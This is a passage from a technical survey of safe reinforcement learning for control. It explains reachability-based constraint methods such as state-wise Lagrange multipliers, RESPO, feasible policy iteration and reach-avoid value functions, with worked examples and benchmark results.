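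Enforcing the final constraint from the start can make an algorithm slow and overly cautious. Yang and colleagues give constrained policy optimisation (CPO) as an example. CPO tries to meet a cost limit at every update, but early in training it often finds no nearby policy that does. It then reduces cost alone and ignores the reward until the limit is met.

### Different aims on each side of the boundary

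Yu and colleagues state the problem with two aims, one for each side of the largest feasible set $S_f$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\Big[V^\pi(s)\,\mathbf 1(s\in S_f)-V_h^\pi(s)\,\mathbf 1(s\notin S_f)\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad V_h^\pi(s)\le 0\ \text{ for every starting state } s\in S_f.$$

Here $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. From a feasible start, the policy maximises its return and must never violate the constraint. From an infeasible start, a violation is certain, so the objective is only to keep the worst violation small. If the starting states include all of $S_f$, every policy that satisfies the constraint has the largest possible feasible set.

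The braking car shows how the aims differ. The table compares three policies that brake at a constant strength from 10 m/s in the simulation, with the reward $-a^2$ and $\gamma=0.99$. (The last step at 7 m/s² is gentler, because the car has almost stopped.)

| Braking (m/s²) | Discounted return | Largest h from 8 m | Largest h from 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −455 | +2.5 | +6.5 |
| 7 | −647 | −0.35 | +3.65 |
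| 10 | −956 | −2.5 | +1.5 |

From 8 m, the constraint rules out the gentlest policy, and braking at 7 m/s² has the better return of the remaining two. From 4 m, all three policies crash, so the return no longer counts, and full braking is best because it overshoots by only 1.5 m.

An algorithm cannot optimise this objective directly, because $S_f$ is unknown. The three methods below differ mainly in what they use in place of $S_f$.

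### A separate penalty weight for each state

Yu and colleagues use a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty weight that training adjusts until the constraint holds. Most methods for cost budgets need a single weight, since they have a single constraint. A constraint on every state needs a weight $\lambda(s)\ge 0$ for every state, which a separate network supplies. Training looks for a balance point of

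$$\min_\pi\max_\lambda\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\Big[-V^\pi(s)+\lambda(s)\,V_h^\pi(s)\Big].$$

Training updates the policy to lower this expression and the weights to raise it. The weight at a state $s$ grows while $V_h^\pi(s)$ is positive and shrinks, but not below zero, while it is negative. At a feasible state, the weight only has to grow until the policy satisfies the constraint. At an infeasible state, $V_h^\pi(s)$ stays positive under every policy, so the weight grows without bound and eventually outweighs the reward. The formula therefore reproduces the two aims without prior knowledge of $S_f$.

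In the table, braking at 7 m/s² is the best of the three options for weights between about 67 and 144. The gentlest braking is best below 67, and full braking is best above 144. These thresholds are the same at 8 m and at 4 m because the starting distance shifts all three values of $h$ equally. With a single weight, the car would therefore brake equally hard from both distances, either too gently at 4 m or harder than necessary at 8 m. Separate weights avoid this because they can settle near 67 at 8 m and rise past 144 at 4 m.

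An infinite weight would make the training loss diverge, so in the theory it is capped at $\lambda_{\max}$. Yu and colleagues prove that the solution approaches the original problem's solution as the cap goes to infinity. With a finite cap, the policy still trades safety for reward in some infeasible states. If the cap were 100, the car at 4 m would brake at 7 m/s² and overshoot by 3.65 m instead of 1.5 m.

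### Three learning speeds

The reward critic and safety critic evaluate the policy, the policy follows the critics and the weights, and the weights respond to the policy. If all of them changed equally fast, each would be chasing moving targets. The convergence proof therefore gives them different step sizes. The two critics learn fastest, at rate $\beta_1(k)$ in update $k$, the policy more slowly at $\beta_2(k)$, and the weights slowest at $\beta_3(k)$. The proof requires

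$$\sum_k\beta_i(k)=\infty,\qquad \sum_k\beta_i(k)^2<\infty,\qquad \frac{\beta_2(k)}{\beta_1(k)}\to 0,\qquad \frac{\beta_3(k)}{\beta_2(k)}\to 0.$$

The rates $k^{-0.6}$, $k^{-0.8}$ and $k^{-1}$ meet these conditions. The first condition lets each part move as far as necessary, and the second makes random errors average out. The last two make the critics learn so much faster than the policy, and the policy so much faster than the weights, that each faster part has practically converged by the time the slower one changes noticeably. The proof can then treat each slower part as fixed while a faster one settles.

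Yu and colleagues conclude that the policy converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy. They assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and constraint values, and networks whose outputs and slopes change smoothly. They also assume that the network can represent a single policy that keeps all the feasible starting states safe.

Their experiments do not meet these conditions, as they acknowledge. The states are continuous, and every run is finite, so the step sizes cannot add up to infinity. In their quadrotor experiment, the gap between learning rates narrowed during training. The policy's rate began at a fifth of the critics' rate and ended equal to it, although the policy changed only at every fourth update. The proof also treats the safety critic as exact once it has converged, but the critic learns with Fisac's discounted rule, which can miss distant violations.

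### Weighting by the probability of a violation

Ganai and colleagues raise two objections to this method. It assumes that the same action always leads to the same next state, and the largest violation gives the policy little to learn from when training removes only smaller ones. Their method, RESPO, replaces $V_h^\pi$ with $V_c^\pi$, the discounted sum of violations, where $h$ is zero at safe states and positive elsewhere. In place of the yes-or-no question of whether a state is feasible, it uses the estimated probability $p(s)$ that even a very safe policy will violate the constraint:

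$$\min_\pi\max_\lambda\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\Big[(1-p(s))\big(-V^\pi(s)+\lambda V_c^\pi(s)\big)+p(s)\,V_c^\pi(s)\Big].$$

If $p(s)=0$, the policy maximises reward subject to $V_c^\pi(s)=0$. If $p(s)=1$, it only reduces violations. In between, dividing by $1-p(s)$ shows that violations have a weight of

$$\lambda+\frac{p(s)}{1-p(s)}$$

relative to reward. The second term is the odds of a violation, which are 1 at $p=0.5$, 9 at $p=0.9$ and 99 at $p=0.99$. RESPO therefore needs only one shared $\lambda$, because $p$ supplies the difference between states.

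Discounting makes the learned $p$ too low when the violation is still some steps away. The car at 4 m and 10 m/s violates the constraint on the sixth step even under full braking, so its $p$ should be 1. The learned estimate is $0.99^6\approx 0.94$, and the odds add only 16 to the weight instead of infinity. The multiplier $\lambda$ must provide the rest of the incentive to brake.

RESPO's critics learn fastest, followed by the policy, $p$ and finally $\lambda$. The order of the policy and $p$ matters because $p$ should describe a policy that is as safe as possible, not whichever policy training has reached so far. As $\lambda$ rises, the policy becomes safer, and $p$ follows it. The policy converges to a local optimum of the objective under smoothness and step-size assumptions like those of Yu and colleagues, again with finitely many states and actions.

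The proof needs a large $\lambda$. Ganai and colleagues derive a value above which any reduction in violations outweighs any gain in reward:

$$\lambda>\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{T}\,H_\Delta\,P_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $T$ the length of an episode, $H_\Delta$ the smallest difference between two violation sizes, and $P_{\min}$ the smallest probability of reaching any state that occurs. Even with $R_{\max}=H_\Delta=P_{\min}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, an episode of 1,000 steps gives about 2.3 million. This is a sufficient condition, and smaller weights may work, but then the guarantee that safety comes first no longer applies. (Under further assumptions, RESPO's objective also guarantees that the system returns to the feasible set where it can.)

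### Growing the set round by round

Both methods promise safety only at the end of training. Yang and colleagues object that such methods can alternate between too much and too little caution on the way there. Their feasible policy iteration extends *policy iteration*, a classical algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the return $V^\pi(s)$ of the current policy from every state.
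2. Compute a feasibility function $F^\pi$, such as the decay function, to find the policy's feasible set $S_f^\pi$.
3. Improve the policy at every state. Inside $S_f^\pi$, choose the action with the best return among those that lead to another state in $S_f^\pi$. Outside it, choose the action whose next state has the lowest $F^\pi$.

This method applies the two aims to the current policy's own feasible set. That set always contains a permitted action, the one the policy takes, so the method does not need the largest feasible set.

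Suppose the car starts with a policy that always brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 10.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, so a car at 8 m with that speed is outside the policy's feasible set, although it is inside the largest feasible set. The update therefore ignores the reward and selects the action that delays a violation longest. Several braking strengths tie because the decay function counts whole steps. If the update picks the strongest, the car brakes fully and moves to 7 m at 9 m/s, then to 6.1 m at 8 m/s and 5.3 m at 7 m/s. Half-strength braking from 7 m/s takes 5.25 m, so the car is now inside the first policy's feasible set and can stay there, which makes the starting state at 8 m feasible for the new policy.

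With ties broken this way, one round moves the boundary at 10 m/s from 10.5 m to 5.5 m, the true limit. In the next round, the update at 8 m allows any braking strength, because even coasting leaves the car 7 m away at 10 m/s, beyond the 5.5 m limit. The update then selects the braking strength with the highest return.

At 4 m and 10 m/s, no update can make the state feasible. Under the half-strength policy, the car hits the obstacle on the fifth step at 8 m/s. Full braking delays the collision to the sixth step and lowers the impact speed to 5 m/s. However, in the first round the decay function gives every action the same value, because half-strength braking afterwards leads to a violation on the fifth step whatever the car does first. A feasibility function that also measures the size of the violation would favour braking.

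### Why the region never shrinks

If the new policy starts in the old feasible set, it stays there. Every state in that set satisfies the constraint, so the policy never violates it. The new feasible set therefore contains the old one.

Outside the set, the proof uses the recursion for $F$. Let $R^{\pi}$ apply one step of this recursion under policy $\pi$. Then $R^{\pi}F^\pi=F^\pi$, and because the new policy $\pi'$ chooses the action with the lowest next value, $R^{\pi'}F^\pi\le F^\pi$. Lower inputs to $R^{\pi'}$ give lower outputs, so applying it repeatedly never raises the result, which converges to $F^{\pi'}$. Hence $F^{\pi'}\le F^\pi$ at every state. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that, inside the old set, the return never decreases.

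Yang and colleagues also prove a rate of convergence. If $F^*$ is the lowest value that any policy can achieve at each state, then after $k$ rounds

$$\|F^{\pi_k}-F^*\|_\infty\le\gamma^k\,\|F^{\pi_0}-F^*\|_\infty.$$

For the decay function, this bound means that after $k$ rounds the policy stays safe for at least $k$ steps from every state where staying safe is possible. These states make up the largest feasible set, where $F^*=0$. If the policy first violates the constraint after $N$ steps from such a state, then $F^{\pi_k}=\gamma^N$, and the bound gives $\gamma^N\le\gamma^k$, or $N\ge k$.

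The proof benefits from having finitely many states. With $n$ states, a fixed policy must revisit a state within $n$ steps and then repeats the same cycle forever. If it has not violated the constraint by then, it never will, so $n$ rounds are enough to reach the largest feasible set. With infinitely many states, successive rounds could keep postponing a violation without eliminating it. A finite problem also lets the algorithm store an exact value for every state and change the action in one state without affecting the others, which a neural network cannot do.

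Deterministic dynamics also matter because the update requires an action that is certain to lead to another state in the set. If a gust of wind can push the car out of the set whatever action the car takes, no action qualifies, and the feasible set may be empty.

The neural version, FPI-SAC, builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that reuses stored transitions. To keep the policy inside the set, it adds the penalty $-\frac1t\log(0.1-G(s,a))$ to the policy's loss, where $G$ is a safety critic for the decay function and 0.1 is the threshold mentioned earlier. The penalty goes to infinity as $G$ approaches 0.1. Training raises $t$ in stages, which lets the policy move closer to the edge of the set. Yang and colleagues argue that this preserves the set's growth because every intermediate policy stays inside it. That would hold with an exact critic and small enough updates, but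 critic errors or an overly large update can still remove states from the set.

### Results on small control tasks

Yu and colleagues tested their method on the quadrotor from the previous section, which can't follow its whole circle without leaving the permitted altitudes. On average over five runs, their method learned to avoid violations and closely tracked the permitted part of the circle. Two versions of SAC, one with a cost budget and one with a fixed penalty in the reward, had higher returns but violated the altitude limits. The quadrotor stayed safe with a barrier function but only moved horizontally, and it flew above the upper limit with a safety index. All the evaluation runs started from hovering, where staying safe is easiest.

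The earlier comparison between a learned decay function and hand-made barriers was part of a larger test, in which Yang and colleagues compared five algorithms on the same four control tasks, with a long-horizon planner as a near-optimal reference. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation, with the normalised return in brackets, where 0 matches the planner and −1 matches random actions. "Budget" marks algorithms with a penalty weight for a cost budget, and PPO is a standard algorithm that learns from fresh trajectories.

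| Algorithm | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPI-SAC | 0% (−0.01) | 0% (−0.25) | 0% (−0.10) | 0% (−0.03) |
| SAC with budget | 0% (−0.20) | 0% (−0.22) | 0% (−0.59) | 8.9% (−5.81) |
| PPO with budget | 2.8% (−1.54) | 8.7% (−0.36) | 2.9% (−0.62) | 100% (−94.34) |
| CPO | 4.2% (0.17) | 100% (−17.56) | 0% (−0.04) | 0% (−0.06) |
| SAC with barrier | 4.2% (−0.07) | 0% (−3.84) | 8.7% (−1.34) | 31.1% (−28.43) |

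FPI-SAC was the only algorithm that avoided violations on all four tasks, and its returns were close to the best safe ones. But the percentages correspond to only about 15 to 24 starting states per task, each tested with three training runs, so a narrow band of states wrongly judged safe could easily lie between the tested states. Plots made during training showed the learned sets growing towards the largest feasible ones.

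On four grid worlds, where tables can store exact values, feasible policy iteration quickly reached zero violations and the best return. A version with a penalty weight learned more slowly and oscillated. It must raise the weight step by step until a dangerous action scores worse than a safe one, while feasible policy iteration removes the dangerous action as soon as it identifies that action as infeasible.

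### Results on larger benchmarks

Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards. The robot senses its surroundings through readings like a laser scanner's, so its input has dozens of dimensions. Yu and colleagues tested a wheeled car, a simpler point-shaped robot and a four-legged robot with 12 motors. Their method had the lowest violation rates, and its returns were comparable with or better than those of PPO with a cost budget, a barrier function or a safety index.

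The paper reports that its method violates constraints more often early in training. The method explores up to the edge of the feasible set instead of staying well inside, and it is safe only after it has converged. Violations do little harm in a simulator, but they could damage a real robot before the method converges.

Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO on six tasks from three benchmarks, training each method for nine million steps with five random seeds. RESPO generally earned the most reward among the safe methods and had few violations. It had none on a task where a running robot must not go too far backwards. When another safe method earned more reward than RESPO, that method had several times as many violations. In PointButton, for example, where a robot presses buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, the method of Yu and colleagues earned slightly more reward but had over three times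 as many violations.

This comparison may understate what a reachability value can do. If Ganai and colleagues implemented the rival method with their own $h$, which is zero at every safe state, its critic would learn the same value for a near miss as for a wide safety margin.

Ablations support RESPO's design more directly. Keeping $p$ but replacing the sum of violations with the largest violation made violations rise sharply. Keeping the sum but removing $p$, with a budget of zero, produced a safe policy that earned almost no reward, because $\lambda$ grew quickly and overwhelmed the return. Raising or lowering the learning rate of $p$ by a factor of 10 roughly halved the reward, and a factor of 100 brought it close to zero.

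Ganai and colleagues also used separate estimates of $p$ to rank constraints. Two drones had to fly through a tunnel one at a time, without touching the walls and while keeping at least 0.5 m apart. They were also meant to stay within 0.8 m of each other if possible. The distance rules count in the objective only to the extent that the drones can avoid the walls. RESPO's drones reached their goals without touching a wall, although they briefly broke both distance rules. Under the three methods that simply added up the penalties, the drones hit the walls.

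### When there are two good ways round an obstacle

The policies described so far either output one action or sample from a distribution with a single peak, so they cannot represent two separate routes around an obstacle. FISOR's diffusion policy can represent both, but it learns from recorded data. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) trains a diffusion policy while the system interacts with its environment.

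For fixed critics, their method defines the ideal distribution of actions at each state:

$$\pi^*(a|s)\propto\begin{cases}e^{\alpha Q_r(s,a)}\,\mathbf 1(Q_h(s,a)\le 0)&\text{if }V_h(s)\le 0,\\ e^{-\beta Q_h(s,a)}&\text{if }V_h(s)>0.\end{cases}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how strongly the distribution is concentrated on the best actions. There are no recorded actions to imitate, so the policy network learns the *score*, the direction in which the logarithm of this distribution rises fastest. That direction is $\alpha\nabla_aQ_r$ for safe actions inside the set and $-\beta\nabla_aQ_h$ outside it. To choose an action, the network starts with random noise and moves it along the learned direction in five steps, so different starting noise can lead to different peaks of the distribution. In a quadrotor test, the same policy took both routes around the obstacles from nearly identical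 starting states.

Which case applies depends on $V_h(s)$, the minimum of $Q_h$ over all actions. The method estimates this minimum from one action drawn from the policy and several random variations of it. A small sample may miss the safest action, so for a given critic, any sampling error overestimates the minimum and makes the state appear less safe. Increasing the sample from 8 to 32 actions removed all observed violations in a three-dimensional quadrotor task but left the quadrotor further from its target.

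Li and colleagues reran the older methods on two tasks in which a robot must move forwards without exceeding a speed limit. The cost is the number of steps per episode in which the robot exceeds the limit. CAL and ALGD are recent methods that enforce a cost budget, here 25 steps, and ALGD also uses a diffusion policy. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Method | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost |
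|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 45 | 0.5 | 2754 | 0.0 |
| RESPO | 37 | 8.4 | 2323 | 8.4 |
| Yu and colleagues | 75 | 14.5 | 5014 | 391.7 |
| CAL | 31 | 27.9 | 2631 | 28.3 |
| ALGD | 49 | 6.5 | 2695 | 42.0 |

The new method had the lowest cost on both tasks, after one million training steps compared with RESPO's ten million. The HalfCheetah average for Yu and colleagues' method is misleading because two of its five runs broke the limit at almost every step, and those two account for nearly all of its cost and probably most of its high reward. A method with a convergence proof can therefore still fail completely in some training runs.

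The new method had the best or nearly the best task performance on a planar quadrotor, a three-dimensional quadrotor and a simulated F-16 fighter jet, but it did not lead on every safety measure. In the planar task, where the path repeatedly approaches the limits, it classified the fewest states as safe, and RESPO's safe predictions were correct more often than its own.

The method depends on the safety critic's accuracy, since the critic determines whether the policy pursues reward or safety. Li and colleagues prove that if the critic's error is at most $\varepsilon$, replacing both zero thresholds with $-\varepsilon$ keeps every unsafe state and action out of the case where the policy pursues reward. However, they do not know $\varepsilon$, and they keep the thresholds at zero in their experiments.

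### Updates that improve both return and safety

A penalty weight combines return and risk into a weighted sum, so a single update can also improve one at the expense of the other when the directions that improve them conflict. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, choose a direction that improves both.

For a policy with two parameters, the return might rise fastest in the direction $g_r=(1,0)$ and the risk fall fastest in the direction $g_s=(-0.6,0.8)$. Their inner product is −0.6, so a step along either direction worsens the other objective. Adding the two directions with a weight of 3 on $g_s$ gives $(-0.8,2.4)$, which lowers the return. A weight of 0.3 gives $(0.82,0.24)$, which raises the risk.

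Hao and colleagues' method first removes from each direction the part that opposes the other:

$$g_r'=g_r+0.6\,g_s=(0.64,0.48),\qquad g_s'=g_s+0.6\,g_r=(0,0.8).$$

It then scales the two results to balance their lengths and adds them. In this example, the sum is proportional to $(1,2)$ and has a positive inner product with both original directions. The *cone* in the title is the set of all positive combinations of $g_r'$ and $g_s'$. If the original directions were exactly opposite, both results would be zero, and no small step could improve both aims.

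For the risk, Hao and colleagues extend the decay function so that it also reflects the size of a violation:

$$F^\pi(s)=u(s)+\gamma\,(1-u(s))\,\mathbb{E}\big[F^\pi(s')\big].$$

The number $u(s)$ is 0 at a safe state and approaches 1 as the violation grows. If every violation had $u=1$, $F^\pi$ would be the decay function. When $u$ is small, $F^\pi$ is close to a discounted sum. Unlike the decay function, $F^\pi$ can therefore distinguish a slight overshoot from a serious crash.

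When raising the return and lowering the risk conflict, each update provably does both, given exact gradients and a small enough step. The policy is also guaranteed to reach a chosen low level of risk within a bounded number of updates. This resembles the guarantee of feasible policy iteration but is weaker in one respect, because the risk is a single number for the whole policy and can fall while some individual states become less safe. The proof also assumes exact gradients, but in practice they are estimated from a limited number of trajectories.

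In an emergency-braking test, the learned policy stayed safe from every state tested, and its return was on average 1.05% below the optimum. The constrained baselines fell further below the optimum or violated the constraint. On four nonlinear control tasks, the method had low violation rates and competitive returns.

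## Reaching a target while avoiding failure

The feasible set doesn't show whether a system can finish a task such as landing or delivering a parcel. A parked car, for example, stays safe without ever arriving. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) treats avoiding failure, which it calls *safety*, together with eventually completing a goal, which it calls *liveness*.

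A separate *target function* $\ell(s)$ defines the goal. It is zero or negative inside the *target set* and positive outside it. One example is the distance to the edge of the target, with a negative sign inside. The *reach-avoid set* contains the states from which some policy reaches the target without violating the constraint on the way.

From some states, one policy can reach the target and another can stay safe, but no single policy can do both, so these states are not in the reach-avoid set. The set can also include states from which failure is unavoidable, because its definition ignores everything after arrival. Suppose the braking car's target is the strip between 2 m and 3 m from the wall. A car 4 m away at 10 m/s is certain to crash, but it enters the strip one step later, so its state is in the set. Hsu and colleagues want the definition to work this way for preconditions, such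 as a rule that a car must not enter an intersection before crossing traffic can see it.

### Building the value from the inside out

Take one trajectory and one possible arrival time $\tau$. The worst violation up to that time is the largest $h(s_\kappa)$ with $\kappa\le\tau$. The larger of this number and $\ell(s_\tau)$ is at or below zero exactly when the system is in the target at time $\tau$ and has not yet violated the constraint. Any arrival time will do, so the next step is to take the smallest result over all $\tau$, and then over all policies:

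$$V_{ra}(s)=\min_\pi\ \min_{\tau\ge 0}\ \max\Big\{\ell(s_\tau),\ \max_{0\le\kappa\le\tau}h(s_\kappa)\Big\}.$$

The reach-avoid set is the set where $V_{ra}(s)\le 0$.

To derive the Bellman equation, separate arriving now from arriving later. Arriving now gives $\max\{\ell(s),h(s)\}$. Arriving later gives $\max\{h(s),\min_a V_{ra}(s')\}$, because the present violation counts in either case. The value is the smaller of the two, which simplifies to

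$$V_{ra}(s)=\max\Big\{h(s),\ \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \min_a V_{ra}(s')\big\}\Big\}.$$

### A corridor with a hole

Five numbered cells form a looped corridor, so cell 5 is next to cell 1. Cell 1 is the target, and cell 2 has a hole in the floor. At each step, a robot can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell. From cell 3, the short route to the target takes two steps and crosses the hole, while the long route takes three steps, through cells 4 and 5.

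Let $\ell$ be the number of steps on the shortest route to the target, with $\ell=-1$ inside the target. Let $h$ be minus the number of steps on the shortest route to the hole, with $h=1$ inside the hole.

| | Cell 1 (target) | Cell 2 (hole) | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell$ | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| $h$ | −1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Start, $\max\{\ell,h\}$ | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
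| Round 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Round 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Round 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Value iteration starts with the values for a robot that must arrive immediately, and each round allows one more step. The value of cell 3 becomes negative only in round 3, when the robot has enough steps to take the long route. Cell 2 keeps the value 1 even though it is next to the target, because a robot that starts there has already violated the constraint.

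If a locked door separated cells 5 and 1, a robot in cell 3, 4 or 5 could still stay safe forever or reach the target through the hole, but not both. All three cells would have the value 1.

Maximizing an ordinary discounted sum of rewards gives the right route only if the designer sets a large enough penalty. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for arriving and $-p$ for entering the hole, with discount factor $\gamma=0.9$. From cell 3, the short route has a return of $0.9-p$ and the long one $0.81$, so the robot walks into the hole whenever $p$ is below 0.09.

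### Discounting now errs on the cautious side

The undiscounted equation again has wrong solutions. For a broken-down car 10 m from its target and 3 m from a wall, it reads $V=\max\{-3,\min\{10,V\}\}$. Any number from −3 to 10 satisfies this, and a negative one would mean that the car arrives. Hsu and colleagues make the update a contraction by mixing in the value of stopping immediately:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\max\{\ell(s),h(s)\}+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\ \min\big\{\ell(s),\min_a V(s')\big\}\Big\}.$$

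(Their statement of the learning rule prints a maximum over the next action where this equation needs a minimum.)

This rule accepts too few states, whereas the avoid-only version accepts too many. If $1-\gamma$ is the probability that the episode ends after the present step, an episode that ends before reaching the target counts as a failure. In the corridor with $\gamma=0.9$, cells 5, 4 and 3 have the values −0.80, −0.52 and −0.27. With $\gamma=0.8$, the value of cell 3 rises to +0.34, so the rule wrongly rejects it. Hsu and colleagues prove that the accepted set always lies inside the true set, grows with $\gamma$, and approaches the true set under mild conditions. If $\ell$ is +1 outside the target and −1 inside, the rule with $\gamma=0.99$ rejects every state 69 or more steps from the target.

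*Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines another discounted value. Its update is also a contraction, and its sign shows exactly which states are in the reach-avoid set. Like the plain avoid-only rule, this value is sensitive to small network errors when the outcome is far in the future.

The guarantee of caution holds for exact solutions, but it did not hold for Hsu and colleagues' networks. In one of their tests, a car had to reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one. The *false-success rate*, which is how often the network predicts success but the policy fails, was 6.6% for a car that turned quickly and 7.9% for one that turned slowly. It was 20% for a lunar lander with six state variables. Running the learned policy in an accurate simulator before accepting a state removes these errors, because states from which the policy fails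 are rejected.

A simulation is less reliable when it includes a learned opponent. Hsu and colleagues studied a game in which one car, the attacker, must reach a target before another car, the defender, catches it. They took starting states from which the attacker beat the learned defender and tried $3^{10}=59{,}049$ fixed action sequences for the defender, adding a second round where the first was inconclusive. In 33% of the cases, at least one sequence defeated the attacker.

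Another experiment compared the reach-avoid value with a sum of rewards, using a particle that drifts upwards and can steer only sideways. Two thin obstacles lay below the target. The sum-based policies failed to steer around them when the particle started in the central region, even when training episodes ended at a collision. The reach-avoid policy was correct except near the upper boundary of the set.

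### Arriving and being unable to stay

A system can reach its target safely and then leave it again. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) shows this with an object that moves along a line and has to reach position 1, at any speed. The controller that gets there soonest passes through the target at speed and then oscillates forever. A controller that minimises the long-run distance to the target arrives later but stays there.

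So and Fan call their task *stabilise-avoid*. The system must settle in the target and never violate the constraint. They use a running cost that is zero in the target and positive elsewhere, such as $\ell_+(s)=\max\{\ell(s),0\}$, and solve

$$\min_\pi\ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\ell_+(s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(s_t)\le 0\ \text{ for all } t.$$

If a system keeps leaving the target, it keeps incurring penalties, and their sum is infinite. Earlier work on the problem without the constraint proves that, under mild conditions, the system settles in the target under the best policy. For the constrained problem, So and Fan leave the proof to future work.

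To combine the cost and the constraint, they add a *cost budget* $z$ to the state:

$$\tilde V(s,z)=\min_\pi\max\Big\{\max_{t\ge 0}h(s_t),\ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\ell_+(s_t)-z\Big\}.$$

This is at or below zero exactly when some policy stays safe and spends no more than $z$. The smallest such $z$ is therefore the lowest cost of any safe policy. Optimisation theory calls this rewriting the *epigraph form*. Each step spends part of the budget, which gives the recursion

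$$\tilde V(s,z)=\max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_a\tilde V\big(s',\,z-\ell_+(s)\big)\Big\}.$$

From cell 3 of the corridor, the short route has a total cost of $2+1=3$ and the long one $2+2+1=5$. With a budget of 3, the short route scores $\max\{1,0\}=1$ and the long one $\max\{-1,2\}=2$, so the policy takes the short route into the hole. With a budget of 5, the short route still scores 1 but the long one scores 0, so the policy takes the long route. The budget then falls to 3 in cell 4, 1 in cell 5 and 0 in the target. No smaller budget gives a value at or below zero.

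EFPPO, So and Fan's algorithm, first trains one policy on many random budgets. It then uses bisection to find the smallest workable budget for each of many sampled states, and trains a second network to predict that budget. They prefer a budget to a penalty weight because the training gradients grow with the weight, whereas changing the budget $z$ only shifts one term.

The hardest test was a simulated F-16 with 17 state variables. The aircraft had to settle between 50 and 150 feet above the ground while staying inside a corridor 400 feet wide and 1,000 feet high. A run counted as settled if the aircraft reached the target altitude and stayed there for the last 50 steps. CPPO uses a penalty weight and a cost limit of zero, and PPO with a penalty adds a fixed penalty to the cost.

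| Method | Runs without a violation | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 0% | 91.7% |
| PPO, penalty 1 | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| CPPO | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| EFPPO, budget fixed at 0 | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| EFPPO, budget fixed at 1.8 | 85.6% | 2.2% |
| EFPPO, learned budget | 82.3% | 84.3% |

CPPO and EFPPO with the learned budget were about equally safe, but EFPPO settled 70 times as often. The table counts safety and settling separately, so a run can settle after a violation, but at least 66.6% of the runs with the learned budget must have settled without one. Some starting states may have been infeasible, so the table doesn't show how many violations were avoidable. EFPPO with a generous fixed budget was the safest but almost never settled, because the constraint then dominates the maximum and the policy gains little by approaching the target.

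The same variable can limit quantities such as fuel. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it to find the lowest-cost safe way to reach a target. For random dynamics, *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no requirement with a minimum probability of arriving safely.

### Finding the target when rewards are sparse

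Many tasks give a reward only on arrival. A learner that explores the feasible set can then spend most of its time in safe states that lead nowhere. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Feasible Reachable Policy Iteration*, reduce this waste by extending the constraint decay function to include the target. Let $N_g$ be the number of steps until the policy reaches the target and $N_c$ the number until its first violation. With the signs used here, their function is

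$$F^\pi(s)=\begin{cases}-\gamma^{N_g}&\text{if the target comes first},\\ \gamma^{N_c}&\text{if a violation comes first},\\ 0&\text{if neither ever comes.}\end{cases}$$

With $g(s)=1$ in the target and 0 elsewhere, and the same violation signal $c(s)$ as before, it satisfies

$$F^\pi(s)=c(s)-g(s)+(1-g(s))(1-c(s))\,\gamma F^\pi(s').$$

This recursion is a contraction. In the corridor with $\gamma=0.9$, the long route gives cells 5, 4 and 3 the values −0.9, −0.81 and −0.729. Waiting in cell 4 forever gives that cell the value 0, so the function distinguishes waiting from making progress even before the robot earns any reward.

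The algorithm, FRPI, follows the three steps of feasible policy iteration but replaces the decay function with this function. It optimizes the policy for reward only inside the region where $F^\pi<0$, which excludes safe states from which the policy never reaches the target.

Qin and colleagues prove that the region never shrinks, but the proof assumes that an improved policy never arrives later than the old one. That assumption is reasonable when the only reward comes on arrival, because discounting favours arriving sooner. But if waiting in cell 4 also earned a reward, the update could produce a policy that waits there forever and never reaches the target, even though every state would still pass the test under the old policy's $F^\pi$.

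On four Safety Gym navigation tasks, FRPI had almost no violations by the end of training and converged after 0.5 to 1.2 million training steps. Feasible policy iteration needed about three times as many. These figures assume that two table captions in the paper were swapped, as the units suggest. In a car-following task, FRPI's first accepted region appeared after 5,000 iterations, compared with 75,000 for feasible policy iteration. Part of that gap may come from the thresholds, since feasible policy iteration accepts a state only when its estimate falls to 0.05, while FRPI only needs its estimate to have the correct sign.

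Car following has no natural finishing point, so Qin and colleagues had to define a small target region by hand. They found that the stability of the returns depended on this choice.

### Combining several aims

Settling in the target is sometimes too strict a requirement. An aircraft may only have to pass through a certain airspace and not crash afterwards. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, call this task *reach-always-avoid*. With the signs used here, its value is

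$$\min_\pi\max\Big\{\min_{t\ge 0}\ell(s_t),\ \max_{t\ge 0}h(s_t)\Big\}.$$

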